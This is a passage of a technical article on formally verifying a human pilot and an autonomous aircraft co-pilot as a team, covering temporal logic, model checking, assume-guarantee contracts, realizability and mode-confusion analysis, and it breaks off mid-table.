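# Formal verification of a human pilot and an autonomous co-pilot as one team

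## What it means to verify a pilot and a co-pilot together

Formal verification uses mathematics to decide whether a design meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the design allows. Engineers usually apply it to circuits, communication protocols and control software. When a person shares control of an aircraft or a car with an autonomous co-pilot (an automated partner that monitors, advises and sometimes acts), the system to be verified includes the human, the co-pilot and the vehicle. Engineers write down what this system must always or never do, build a model of it, and have a computer search the model for a violation or prove that there is none.

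*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA review of such arrangements in electric aircraft, defines a human–machine team as at least one person and at least one machine agent working interdependently towards a shared goal. Interdependence matters for verification because each party's work depends on what the other does, so a fact about one of them may establish very little about the outcome.

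In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) work through a case from urban air mobility, the proposed use of aircraft for short passenger trips over cities. The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, Lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and an inertial measurement unit (which tracks the aircraft's own motion). Tall buildings disturb the satellite signal, and the GPS position drifts away from those given by the other two sensors. The co-pilot detects the discrepancy, marks the GPS as unreliable and alerts the pilot. It switches to another sensor only if the pilot agrees.

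Suppose an engineer checks this co-pilot by itself and finds that it detects every bad sensor, raises an alert each time and never switches sensors without the pilot's consent. The aircraft could still navigate by a bad GPS all the way down because the pilot was busy with the landing and never answered the alert. People care that the aircraft stops using a bad sensor, and the co-pilot can't ensure this alone because it needs the pilot's consent to switch.

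### A toy model of the team

A smaller version with two sensors shows how the analysis works. Three variables describe it: the sensor in use (GPS or Lidar), the condition of the GPS (good or bad) and the pilot's answer (none, agree or disagree). In this version, Lidar always works, and once the GPS goes bad it stays bad.

A *state* assigns one value to each variable, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conceivable states. A *transition* is a permitted step from one state to the next. A *run* is an endless sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows a transition at every step. Merz, in the tutorial *Model Checking*, calls the states, initial states and transitions together a *transition system*.

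Each party contributes a rule:

- The environment may leave a good GPS good or turn it bad, at any step.
- The pilot, faced with a bad GPS in use and not yet having answered, agrees or disagrees at the next step. The answer then stands.
- The co-pilot changes from a bad GPS to Lidar at the step after the pilot agrees. Otherwise it leaves the sensor alone.

*Parallel composition* joins the rules into one system. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) defines two common forms: synchronous, where all components move at once, and interleaved, where one moves at a time. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues point out in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, a guide to a widely used verification tool, that an interleaved model may never give a particular component a turn. An interleaved version of the toy model would therefore contain runs in which a willing pilot never gets to answer,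 unless the modeller added a *fairness constraint* to exclude them. The toy model is synchronous, and if it starts with a good GPS in use, it can reach only five of the twelve states.

| State | Sensor in use | GPS | Pilot's answer | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPS | good | none | A, B |
| B | GPS | bad | none | C, D |
| C | GPS | bad | agree | E |
| D | GPS | bad | disagree | D |
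| E | Lidar | bad | agree | E |

*Model checking* is the automatic and exhaustive analysis of such a system. It determines whether a property holds on every run, whereas a flight test or simulation samples only some runs. If the property fails, the model checker normally returns a *counterexample*, a step-by-step run that violates it. A person can search this example by eye, but real models are too large for that, because each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of conceivable states.

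The properties depend on the order of events in time, which *temporal logic* can express. G p means that p holds now and at every later step ("always"). F p means that p holds now or at some later step ("eventually"). O p means that p holds now or held at some earlier step ("once"). *Bounded Model Checking for Past LTL*, by Benedetti and Cimatti, gives the example G (problem → O failure), which means that whenever the system diagnoses a problem, a failure must have occurred. Operators about the future can express everything that operators about the past can, but the past operators keep requirements short and close to the way people phrase them.

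A *safety property* rules out something bad. In the toy, the co-pilot must never take the decision away from the pilot, so whenever Lidar is in use the pilot must previously have agreed:

G (sensor = Lidar → O (answer = agree))

A *response property* promises that one event will follow another. Whenever a bad GPS is in use, eventually either Lidar replaces it or the pilot has disagreed, which the pilot is entitled to do:

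G ((sensor = GPS ∧ gps = bad) → F (sensor = Lidar ∨ answer = disagree))

Here → means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Both properties hold. A run can reach E only through C, where the pilot has agreed. Every run that enters B moves immediately to C or D, so it ends either on Lidar or with a recorded disagreement.

If the pilot can also leave the alert unanswered, state B can follow itself, and the response property fails. The counterexample is the run A, B, B, B and so on forever. Counterexamples to an "eventually" property usually have this form, a finite beginning followed by a loop, because no finite wait can refute "eventually". The co-pilot follows its own rule at every step of this run.

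Redesigning the co-pilot cannot fix this. If the pilot never answers, the response property can hold only if the co-pilot switches to Lidar on its own, which the safety property forbids. A co-pilot can be designed to satisfy either property alone whatever the pilot does, but no co-pilot can guarantee both. Together, the two properties form a *team property*, a requirement on combined behaviour that neither the pilot nor the co-pilot can guarantee alone. A modeller can go further and give the pilot no rule at all. In NuSMV, a variable without an assignment can take any value at any step, so the search covers every possible pilot. The safety property still holds in this model because the co-pilot's rule alone guarantees it, but the response property fails.

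The response property also has no deadline, so a team that changed sensors after an hour would satisfy it. Practical requirements are stricter and therefore easier to refute. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) let the pilot stay silent in the three-sensor case, and the tool found a counterexample of only two steps, in which a bad sensor was still in use although a reliable one had been available.

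### Three questions under one name

An engineer who reports that a pilot and a co-pilot have passed verification may have answered any of three questions, and readers can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to another.

Whether the co-pilot meets its own requirements is a question about its program. For an aircraft with no pilot on board, that may be nearly all there is to verify. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes work in which Webster and colleagues translated the UK's Rules of the Air into logic and checked that the software flying a pilotless aircraft obeyed them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly translated their co-pilot's program into the language of a model checker and showed, among other things, that the co-pilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. The co-pilot in the endless run A, B, B, B would also pass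 that check.

A different problem is whether the team meets the team property if both parties behave as specified. The analyst proves that the property follows from the specifications of the co-pilot and the pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues print the "if" in capitals, once for each party. The proof relies only on the specifications, so it would remain correct even if the co-pilot's code were full of errors or no pilot had ever behaved as specified.

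No proof can settle whether a real pilot will behave as specified. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that engineers cannot place requirements on a human as such, and they treat the pilot's "requirements" as expected behaviour. Experimenters can test that behaviour with people in a simulator, and the interface can sometimes enforce it. For instance, a display might grey out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft is not landing. Greying out a command can keep a pilot from doing the wrong thing, but it cannot make the pilot answer an alert, and the toy model's response property depends on that answer.

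Luckcuck repeats the old software engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers are building the product right, and validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. The questions about the program and the team are verification. The question about the real pilot is validation, and the evidence for it comes from experiments and operating experience. Neogi and colleagues report that specialists already accept that crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect, and that the industry has no settled document on how to validate assumptions about crew reactions in a safety assessment.

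The model of the machine can also differ from the real one. Merz stresses that a model checker analyses only an abstract model, so simplifications can hide real errors and produce counterexamples that no real system would exhibit. The toy model reduces a drifting position signal to "good" or "bad" and would miss any trouble in between.

### Crew resource management as a source of requirements

Verifying the team requires somebody to decide what property it must satisfy and what each party must do for the other. In aviation, much of the answer comes from *crew resource management* (CRM), which trains airline crews to work together. According to *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, investigators had found human error to be a contributing factor in 60 to 80 per cent of airline incidents and accidents. Many of the underlying problems had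 little to do with flying skill. Crews communicated badly, made poor decisions as a group or managed their tasks poorly, while pilot training concentrated on individual technical performance. The argument is the same as in the sensor case. Proficient pilots who coordinate badly do not make a safe flight, so the guidance takes the crew as the unit of training.

Two habits from CRM matter most for a co-pilot. The first is cross-checking, in which each pilot watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems and actively checks what the other does. The FAA says this may be the "last line of defense" against an accident, and its guidance renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". The second is acknowledgement, in which a crew member who passes on information waits for a sign that the colleague has it. Some airlines have written these habits into their checklists and emergency procedures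 as specific callouts and checks. An instruction in that form has a speaker, a trigger and an expected reply, so turning it into a formula takes little further work.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues took acknowledgement and the role of pilot in command from CRM. The pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but has the final say. The co-pilot can detect an unreliable sensor, so CRM requires it to report what it has found and receive the pilot's decision. The interface must therefore carry the co-pilot's alert and the pilot's answer, and the formal model needs a variable for each. Because the pilot has final authority, the team must not change the sensor in use if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. This is why state D in the toy model leads only to itself. The same work cites a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM rules, so the choice reflects pilots'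 views as well as modelling convenience.

Still, CRM was developed for crews of two humans. Neogi and colleagues observe that a single pilot with advanced automation loses the benefits of a second pilot, and they caution that findings about human teams will not carry over directly. They explain that CRM has to require monitoring explicitly because nobody notices a skipped check when all is going well, and people skip checks under time pressure. They also describe a computer simulation of a drone delivery service in which a failing battery was hidden among 60 flights. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly, and accuracy varied with what information each agent had and when it looked. A model in which the pilot always cross-checks, and always correctly, therefore assumes more reliable monitoring than the simulation showed.

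### Five ways to put a human in the model

The methods for verifying pilot and co-pilot together share most of this machinery. They differ mainly in how they model the human, and every result depends on that *human model*. The most direct method gives the pilot a *contract*, a guarantee such as "answers every alert" that holds under stated assumptions, and proves the team property from both parties' contracts. Other researchers model the pilot's understanding of the automation and compare it with the automation itself to find *mode confusion*, where the pilot is wrong about what the automation is doing. A third group describes the pilot's job as a *task model*, a hierarchy of goals, activities and actions, and then systematically adds mistakes to see which ones lead to an unsafe state. Another approach predicts the range of things a pilot might do, or how likely each is, and uses the prediction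 to derive a co-pilot that stays safe. Some analysts first work out which combinations of human and machine actions could cause an accident, before attempting a proof, because a proof doesn't cover dangerous situations that the model leaves out.

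## Giving the pilot a contract

The most direct way to include the pilot in the analysis is to treat the pilot as another component of the aircraft. Engineers already write contracts for sensors and flight computers that state what each part will do and under what conditions. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compare a contract to a datasheet, which guarantees performance only within a stated range of use. In AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), a project with NASA, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote contracts for both the pilot and the co-pilot and used them to prove properties of the team.

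A contract for the pilot lets engineers write down what their designs assume the pilot will do. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) reports that errors inside a single component of aircraft software are relatively rare. Most problems appear when engineers put components together, and many of those come from incomplete or incorrect requirements. The same kind of problem can arise where the pilot and the co-pilot work together. If the model leaves the pilot out, an engineer whose design depends on the pilot answering an alert has nowhere to write that down, so only that engineer knows about it.

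A contract makes this private belief a named assumption in the model, which other people can dispute. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems in which software controls physical machinery, and found that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form. It counts a statement as an assumption only if an observation could show it to be false, which excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". The pilot's contract meets that standard because a single unanswered alert in a simulator would contradict it.

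Because the proof uses only the contracts, it applies to every pilot and every version of the co-pilot's software that satisfy them. Engineers can complete it before the software exists and then give the co-pilot's contract to the supplier as a specification. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) call this approach virtual integration in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*.

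### Assume-guarantee reasoning

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* derives a property of a whole system from the contracts of its parts. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *AGREE Users Guide*, illustrate it with a system that receives a whole number below 10 and must output a number below 50. The system has three components:

- A assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees an output of less than twice its input.
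- B takes A's output, assumes that it is below 20, and guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15.
- C adds the outputs of A and B.

The system's input is at most 9, so A outputs at most 17. That is below 20, so B's assumption holds, and B outputs at most 31. C therefore outputs at most 48, and the system meets its requirement. This argument doesn't depend on how A or B computes its output.

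If the signals can be fractions, the same contracts no longer guarantee a total below 50. With an input of 9.5, A may output almost 19 and B almost 34, and the guide shows a counterexample in which the total reaches exactly 50. The engineer then has to tighten a contract. The total is always less than 15 plus four times the input, so changing the system's assumption to an input of at most 8.75 would be enough.

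For a system that runs step by step, the rule needs one more operator. H p means that p has held at every step up to and including now. The proof of a team property then has this form:

H(team's assumptions) ∧ H(pilot's guarantees) ∧ H(co-pilot's guarantees) ∧ H(sensors' guarantees) → team property

Before using a component's guarantees, the analyst has to show that its assumptions hold, as with B above. This can go wrong when components feed each other. Backes and colleagues describe two components wired in a loop, each of which assumes a positive input and guarantees a positive output. Each assumption is supported only by the other component's guarantee. A pilot and a co-pilot also form a loop, because one sends alerts and the other answers. The remedy is to put the components in a fixed order. When checking a component's assumptions at the present step, the analyst can use the present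 guarantees of components earlier in the order, but only guarantees from previous steps for the others.

### From a diagram to a solver

Bhattacharyya and colleagues modeled the pilot and co-pilot in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a standard language for embedded systems. An AADL model lists components, their inputs and outputs, and the connections between them. AGREE (Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment) extends AADL to let engineers attach contracts to the components and check those contracts.

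AGREE translates the model and its contracts into Lustre, a language in which every variable has one value per step. *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns Using Observers* (2016) describes the resulting program as a set of variables, a transition relation (the permitted steps) and a list of properties to prove. When AGREE analyses the team, it adds the team property to the list and uses the pilot's guarantee to restrict the permitted steps, in effect removing every step in which the pilot ignores an alert.

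A model checker such as JKind then translates the program into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables can make a formula true. The checker uses *k-induction*, according to Loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, the tool's project page. It first looks for a violation within the first k steps of a run. It then looks for any k consecutive steps that satisfy the property and lead to a step that violates it. If neither exists, the property holds at every step of every run.

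One of the team properties, that the sensor in use is always one of those on board, shows how this works with k = 1. Suppose the property holds at the start. At each later step, the co-pilot either keeps the current sensor or changes to one it has recommended, and it recommends only sensors on board. Therefore, if the property holds before a step, it also holds afterward.

AGREE doesn't check everything in the model. Engineers can add "assert" statements, which the tool accepts without proof. Gacek and colleagues warn in their guide that using these statements is "extremely dangerous". AGREE also assumes that contracts at the lowest level of the architecture are true, so somebody must verify them by other means, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains. For the co-pilot, that means checking its program against its contract. The pilot is also a lowest-level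 component, but has no program to check.

### The contracts of the air taxi team

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' model has six components: the pilot, the co-pilot, the three position sensors and a weight-on-wheels sensor. The weight-on-wheels sensor shows when the aircraft has landed, after which nobody can abort the landing.

The requirements came from two scenarios. In the first, the GPS drifts between tall buildings. In the second, the pilot is about to land and sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad. The pilot calls off the landing, which brings up a checklist for choosing another site. The co-pilot reminds the pilot about the bad GPS, calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot can accept it or ask for alternatives. The researchers chose one scenario in which the co-pilot detects the trouble first and one in which the pilot does, and the pilot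 has the final say in both.

The pilot's main guarantee concerns alerts. For sensor 1, the GPS, it reads as follows, where prev(p) is the value of p one step earlier, ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "exactly when":

prev(¬reliable₁) ↔ (answer₁ = agree ∨ answer₁ = disagree)

The pilot gives an answer about the GPS exactly when the co-pilot reported it unreliable one step before. The other two sensors have matching guarantees. Because the co-pilot reports on every sensor at every step, the pilot must keep answering at each step for as long as the GPS is reported unreliable. The guarantees also mean that the pilot never comments on a sensor that the co-pilot considers reliable.

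The co-pilot has a rule for the sensor in use:

- If the co-pilot recommended no sensor at the previous step, it keeps the present one.
- If it did recommend a sensor and the pilot now agrees that the one in use is unreliable, it changes to the recommended sensor.
- In every other case, it keeps the present one.

The co-pilot counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is within a horizontal and a vertical limit of at least one other sensor's reading. The limits depend on the aircraft's height above the ground.

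The researchers used these contracts to prove nine properties of the team, all about the sensors and none about the choice of a new landing site.

| Property | What it requires | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors. | The pilot's guarantee |
| 2, 3, 4 | It never happens that only sensor 1, only sensor 2 or only sensor 3 is reliable. | The definition of "reliable" |
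| 5 | Unless the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the co-pilot recommends keeping it. | The co-pilot's recommendations |
| 6 | If the pilot agrees that the sensor in use is unreliable and the co-pilot has recommended another, the team changes to that one. | The co-pilot's rule for changing sensors |
| 7 | If the pilot disagrees, the sensor in use stays the same. | The co-pilot's rule for changing sensors |
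| 8 | If an unreliable sensor is in use, then the pilot disagreed, or the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. | Both parties' guarantees |
| 9 | The sensor in use is one of those on board. | The co-pilot's rule, applied step by step |

Properties 2 to 4 follow because closeness is mutual. If the GPS is close to the Lidar, the Lidar is close to the GPS, so whenever one sensor is reliable, at least one other is too. Properties 6 and 7 are the two parts of the co-pilot's own rule. The co-pilot can satisfy both whatever the pilot does, but it can't guarantee Property 8 without the pilot.

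### Deriving property 8

For the GPS, property 8 reads:

(in use = 1 ∧ ¬reliable₁) → (answer₁ = disagree ∨ prev(reliable₁) ∨ ¬prev(available))

"Available" means that at least one sensor on board is reliable. The formula allows flying on an unreliable GPS in three cases. The proof assumes that the GPS is in use and unreliable now, and that neither of the last two cases holds. The GPS was therefore already unreliable one step ago, and some other sensor was reliable at that time. It remains to show that the pilot disagreed.

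1. The co-pilot reported the GPS unreliable one step ago. By the pilot's guarantee, the pilot has now answered, so the answer is either "agree" or "disagree".
2. The GPS was also in use one step ago. Otherwise the co-pilot must have just changed to it, which requires an earlier recommendation of the GPS. But the co-pilot recommends only reliable sensors, and the GPS was unreliable.
3. Suppose the answer is "agree". A reliable sensor was available one step ago, so the co-pilot recommended one, and it wasn't the GPS. By the rule for changing sensors, that other sensor is in use now.
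4. The GPS is in use now, so the answer can't be "agree". The pilot disagreed.

In a run where the GPS becomes unreliable at step 5, property 8 holds at that step because the fault is new. By step 6 the pilot has responded, and either the aircraft has switched to another sensor or the pilot has rejected the alert. The first step has no previous step, so the model uses "reliable" as the previous value, and the property can't fail there.

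Steps 2 and 3 rely on the rule that the co-pilot recommends a reliable sensor when one is available. Without this rule, the co-pilot could recommend the GPS itself. The pilot would agree that the GPS is unreliable, and the co-pilot would "change" to the recommended sensor, which is the GPS. Both would have kept the rest of their contracts, but the aircraft would still be flying on a bad sensor even though a reliable one is available. The same thing happens if the co-pilot recommends nothing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included a check on the new sensor's reliability in their AGREE requirements, but the co-pilot's program turned out not to perform it.

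Unlike the response property of the two-sensor toy, property 8 has a deadline, which is one step. However, the logic does not fix how long a step lasts. A step of a tenth of a second would be too short for any human to meet the contract, while a step of half a minute would allow an aircraft to follow a bad position for that long on the way to a landing pad.

### What the contracts permit

Of the nine properties proved about the team, property 1 only restates the analysis's assumption that the pilot answers alerts. When Ganeriwala and colleagues later let the pilot stay silent, they described the failure of this property as trivial. Most of the others restate a definition or one of the co-pilot's rules. Writing such properties down can catch mistakes in the model, but the interesting claim about the team is property 8.

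Even property 8 is weaker than it sounds, because "reliable" means only that a sensor agrees with another one. Suppose the GPS and the Lidar both place the aircraft 200 metres east of where it is, which is outside the limit, while the inertial unit is right. The GPS and the Lidar agree with each other, so the co-pilot counts both as reliable and the inertial unit as unreliable. If the inertial unit is in use, the co-pilot alerts the pilot and recommends one of the other two. The pilot agrees, and the team switches from a correct position reading to a wrong one without violating any of the nine properties.

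Sensors can fail together for ordinary reasons. For example, engineers often correct an inertial unit with GPS readings, so the unit could inherit the GPS error. Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that the Lidar and the inertial unit can be wrong too, although their scenario presumes that both are better than the GPS.

Closing the gap would require adding the aircraft's true position to the model as a variable, along with an assumption about the sensors, such as that at most one is wrong at a time. If correct sensors read within half the limit of the true position, a wrong sensor that counts as reliable is off by at most one and a half times the limit, because it must read within the limit of a correct one. This result would be about where the aircraft actually is, but two sensors with a common fault would violate the assumption that at most one is wrong.

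The pilot's contract has a similar gap because it requires an answer but not a correct one. A pilot who rejects every alert satisfies it. The aircraft may then keep flying on a bad GPS, and property 8 still holds because the pilot disagreed. A pilot who accepts every alert also satisfies the contract, but then the co-pilot makes the decisions and the pilot's final authority is a formality. Wrong answers could have longer-lasting effects in the 2025 version of the co-pilot, which learns from the pilot's answers and becomes less likely to raise alerts similar to those the pilot rejected. Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled the exchange of alerts and answers but left the learning out of the architecture.

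One could strengthen the contract so that the pilot agrees only when the sensor is wrong and disagrees only when it is right. This would make the team property much stronger but also much harder to believe. An experimenter with a stopwatch can check whether pilots answer alerts, but whether they judge sensors correctly depends on the weather, the display, their workload and many other factors. The whole approach involves this trade-off between strength and believability, and the proof doesn't determine how strong the contract should be.

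Tools can at least show how much a proof requires of the pilot. *The JKind Model Checker* (2017) describes a feature, used by AGREE, that traces a proof back to the requirements behind it. An engineer could use it to see which of the pilot's guarantees a team property depends on. Rouquette and colleagues use another tool, Pacti, to calculate a missing component's contract from the contracts of the whole system and its existing parts. If engineers treated the pilot as the missing component, they could calculate what the pilot must guarantee instead of guessing and checking. This is only a suggestion so far. Rouquette and colleagues applied Pacti to a spacecraft and to an aircraft's fuel and cooling system, and it handles only linear inequalities, not a pilot's answers.

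Bhattacharyya and colleagues can answer much of this by saying that the pilot's guarantees only record expected behaviour, which simulator trials can test and the interface can partly enforce. They also planned later work on pilots who are too busy to answer. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the finished project did analyse faults such as a delayed response.

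The reply works well for cases when the pilot doesn't answer, because the contract includes an expectation about answering that trials can confirm or refute. It helps less with wrong answers, because the contract includes no expectation about correctness. Pilots in a trial could answer every alert on time, get half of them wrong, and still satisfy the contract.

The contract also forbids the pilot from commenting on a sensor until the co-pilot has reported it unreliable. A pilot who looks out of the window may notice that the aircraft is on the wrong side of a river while all three sensors agree, but in the model this pilot has no way to object. Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, call for research into how well humans in such teams can cope with unforeseen dangers. That ability is a major reason to keep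 a pilot on board, but it is hard to write as a guarantee because whoever writes a guarantee has to foresee the situation.

### Contracts that nobody could keep

A contract can also fail because its requirements contradict each other, which can be discovered without an experiment. A contract is *realizable* if somebody could build a component whose outputs satisfy the guarantees for every sequence of inputs the assumptions allow. This is stronger than consistency, which requires only that some input and output satisfy the guarantees together. Backes and colleagues give the example of a component that receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it, also as a whole number. The contract is consistent because an input of 2 allows an output of 1, but it isn't realizable because no whole number is half of 3.

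Contradictions matter because they make proofs easier. The guarantees restrict the permitted steps, so where two guarantees conflict, no step is possible and the run stops. The model checker finds no violation after that point because the run has no later states. This is a *vacuous proof*, which succeeds only because the model excludes the situation of interest.

Gacek and colleagues saw this happen in a graduate course. Six teams of four students specified the software of a simplified microwave oven and tried to prove three safety requirements from the contracts of its parts. All six succeeded, but only one team had written contracts that could be implemented. Another team had required the remaining seconds to decrease while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. If the oven was cooking with the keypad enabled and nobody pressed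 a button, no value could satisfy both requirements. AGREE's consistency check at the time missed the conflict because both requirements can be satisfied when the oven is off.

Professionals make the same mistake. In the flight control system that Backes and colleagues studied, one requirement set the gain on an actuator command (the factor that multiplies it) to 0 after the command failed, and another set the gain to 1 after a data link failed. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them noticed that both failures could occur together. Realizability analysis revealed the conflict, and the specialists resolved it by deciding which requirement takes precedence.

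The analysis looks for states where the component could get stuck. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) defines a *viable* state as one where, for any valid input, some output satisfies the guarantees and leads to another viable state. A contract is realizable if the component can start in a viable state. Because this definition covers an unlimited number of steps, the practical algorithm examines runs of n steps. One check tests whether every such run from a permitted start can continue, whatever valid input comes next. A second check tests the same for n-step runs from any state. If both checks pass, the contract is realizable. If the first fails, the tool displays the stuck run as a counterexample. If only the second fails, the tool tries a larger n.

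The tool can raise a false alarm, because a well-designed component might avoid the path that leads to the dead end. Gacek and colleagues found no false alarms among the 20 contracts they examined. The tool correctly identified 11 as realizable and 7 as unrealizable, and it ran out of time on the other 2.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list this analysis among the benefits of an architecture model, and it applies to both members of the team. Suppose the toy co-pilot's contract requires it never to use the Lidar without the pilot's agreement, and to stop using a bad GPS within three steps unless the pilot disagrees. Without any assumptions about the pilot, this contract is unrealizable, because a silent pilot leaves the co-pilot with no permitted move. Adding the assumption that the pilot answers at the next step makes the contract realizable, and the pilot's contract must then guarantee that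 answer.

The pilot's contract could have a similar problem. An engineer might add a rule that the pilot gives no answers during the final seconds before touchdown. If an alert came just before those seconds, the contract would both require an answer and forbid it, and any team property about touchdown could pass vacuously. Realizability analysis would reveal the conflict. The engineer could give one rule precedence, or have the pilot's contract assume that no alerts arrive just before the final seconds, which the co-pilot would then have to guarantee.

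The realizability test checks whether any component could keep the contract. It does not account for a pilot's reaction time, attention or fatigue. The pilot's guarantee to answer is realizable because a few lines of code could satisfy it by answering "disagree" one step after every alert, whether or not a person on final approach could keep it.

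## Comparing the pilot's picture of the automation with the automation itself

A pilot can answer every alert on time, as the contract requires, and still endanger the aircraft because of a false belief about what the co-pilot is doing. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, 1999) call it an *automation surprise* when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. They connect one kind, mode confusion (a wrong belief about which mode the system is in), with several crashes. If false beliefs are the main hazard, the model needs a second description of the co-pilot, the pilot's *mental model*, which the pilot uses to predict what the co-pilot will do next. The analysis searches for situations in which the two descriptions disagree.

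### An altitude capture that turned itself off

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates the method on an incident from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew realistic missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot's control panel, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude.

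At 4,000 feet the captain set the autopilot to climb at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to its target for the autopilot to enter a levelling-off mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to limit the climb. At 5,000 feet the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. That explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign of this was a small window on the panel that changed from "ALT" to blank.

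Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode (how it controls the climb) and whether capture is armed. The pilot's picture needs only one variable, whether the pilot expects the climb to stop at the selected altitude. This picture rests on two plausible beliefs, that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it. Both descriptions are state machines that receive the same events.

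| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or hold | Changes to that pitch mode | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if armed | Starts or stops expecting a limit |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | If capture is armed, starts levelling off and disarms capture | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | If levelling off or armed, changes to hold with capture disarmed | Stops expecting a limit |

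The picture leaves out the levelling-off mode, which does no harm in itself. A pilot can operate a machine safely without knowing all its internal details. What matters is that the pilot expects a limit exactly when the autopilot will enforce one:

expects limit ↔ (capture armed ∨ pitch mode = levelling off)

In 0.24 seconds, the model checker Murφ found a reachable state that violates this formula.

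| Step | Pitch mode | Capture | Pilot expects a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | off | no |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | armed | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | levelling off | off | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | off | yes |

The third row satisfies the formula because the autopilot is still levelling off. The last row, which is the captain's sequence, violates it. The model contains no altitudes or speeds, and it allows the aircraft to reach the altitude before nearing it. Such impossible runs can produce false alarms, but they can't hide a disagreement, since every real run is also in the model.

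### Three repairs and a forgetful pilot

Leveson and Palmer had earlier analysed the same incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters hold. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who arms capture and then selects hold unintentionally disarms capture. Rushby therefore let hold suspend capture without disarming it, but a third disagreement appeared. If the pilot presses the capture button again while the aircraft is levelling off, the pilot expects the climb to continue, but the aircraft levels off. Rushby then made the button do nothing during levelling off, and Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no error.

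That last repair also changes the pilot's picture of the autopilot. In Rushby's rules, pressing the button during levelling off affects neither the autopilot nor the pilot's expectation, so the pilot must know that the button has no effect then. But the original picture had no levelling-off mode. A pilot who still held that picture would press the button and expect the climb to continue, which is the third disagreement again.

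Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers, with a rule called "whoops" that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. Murφ found many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, had the pilot read it before every action, and checked for agreement only straight after the pilot's actions. With these changes, Murφ found no errors.

The check could hardly have found any disagreement, because the pilot copies the light, and straight after any action that the rules permit, the light alone determines whether there is a limit. The check would therefore pass whatever the autopilot did on nearing the altitude, even under the original rule that surprised the captain. The blank window on the MD-88's panel was in effect such a light, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice it. The check also misses the case of a pilot who wrongly believes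 that capture is armed and so does nothing while the aircraft climbs through its altitude. Rushby regards disagreements between actions as unimportant because the pilot can still predict what the next action will do, but here the danger is that the pilot takes no action.

### When the display tells the pilot enough

Rushby needs a plausible mental model before the search can start. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who built on Rushby's work, ask instead whether the display and the manual give the operator enough information for the job. Their analysis has four parts:

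- The *machine model* contains all the machine's states and transitions, including the automatic ones.
- The *task specification* sorts those states into classes that the operator has to tell apart.
- The *user model* contains the states and transitions that the manual or training describes.
- The *interface* determines which of the machine's events and states the operator can observe.

For example, a co-pilot might have two modes. In Fly it flies the approach, and in Watch it only monitors while the pilot flies. The pilot presses "engage" to go from Watch to Fly and "release" to go back. If the position sensors disagree while the co-pilot is flying, it drops to Watch by itself, and nothing on the display changes. The task specification has two classes, Fly and Watch, because somebody has to be flying the aircraft. The user model includes the two buttons but not the automatic drop.

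The analyst runs the machine and the user model side by side:

| Event | Co-pilot | Pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Watch | Watch |
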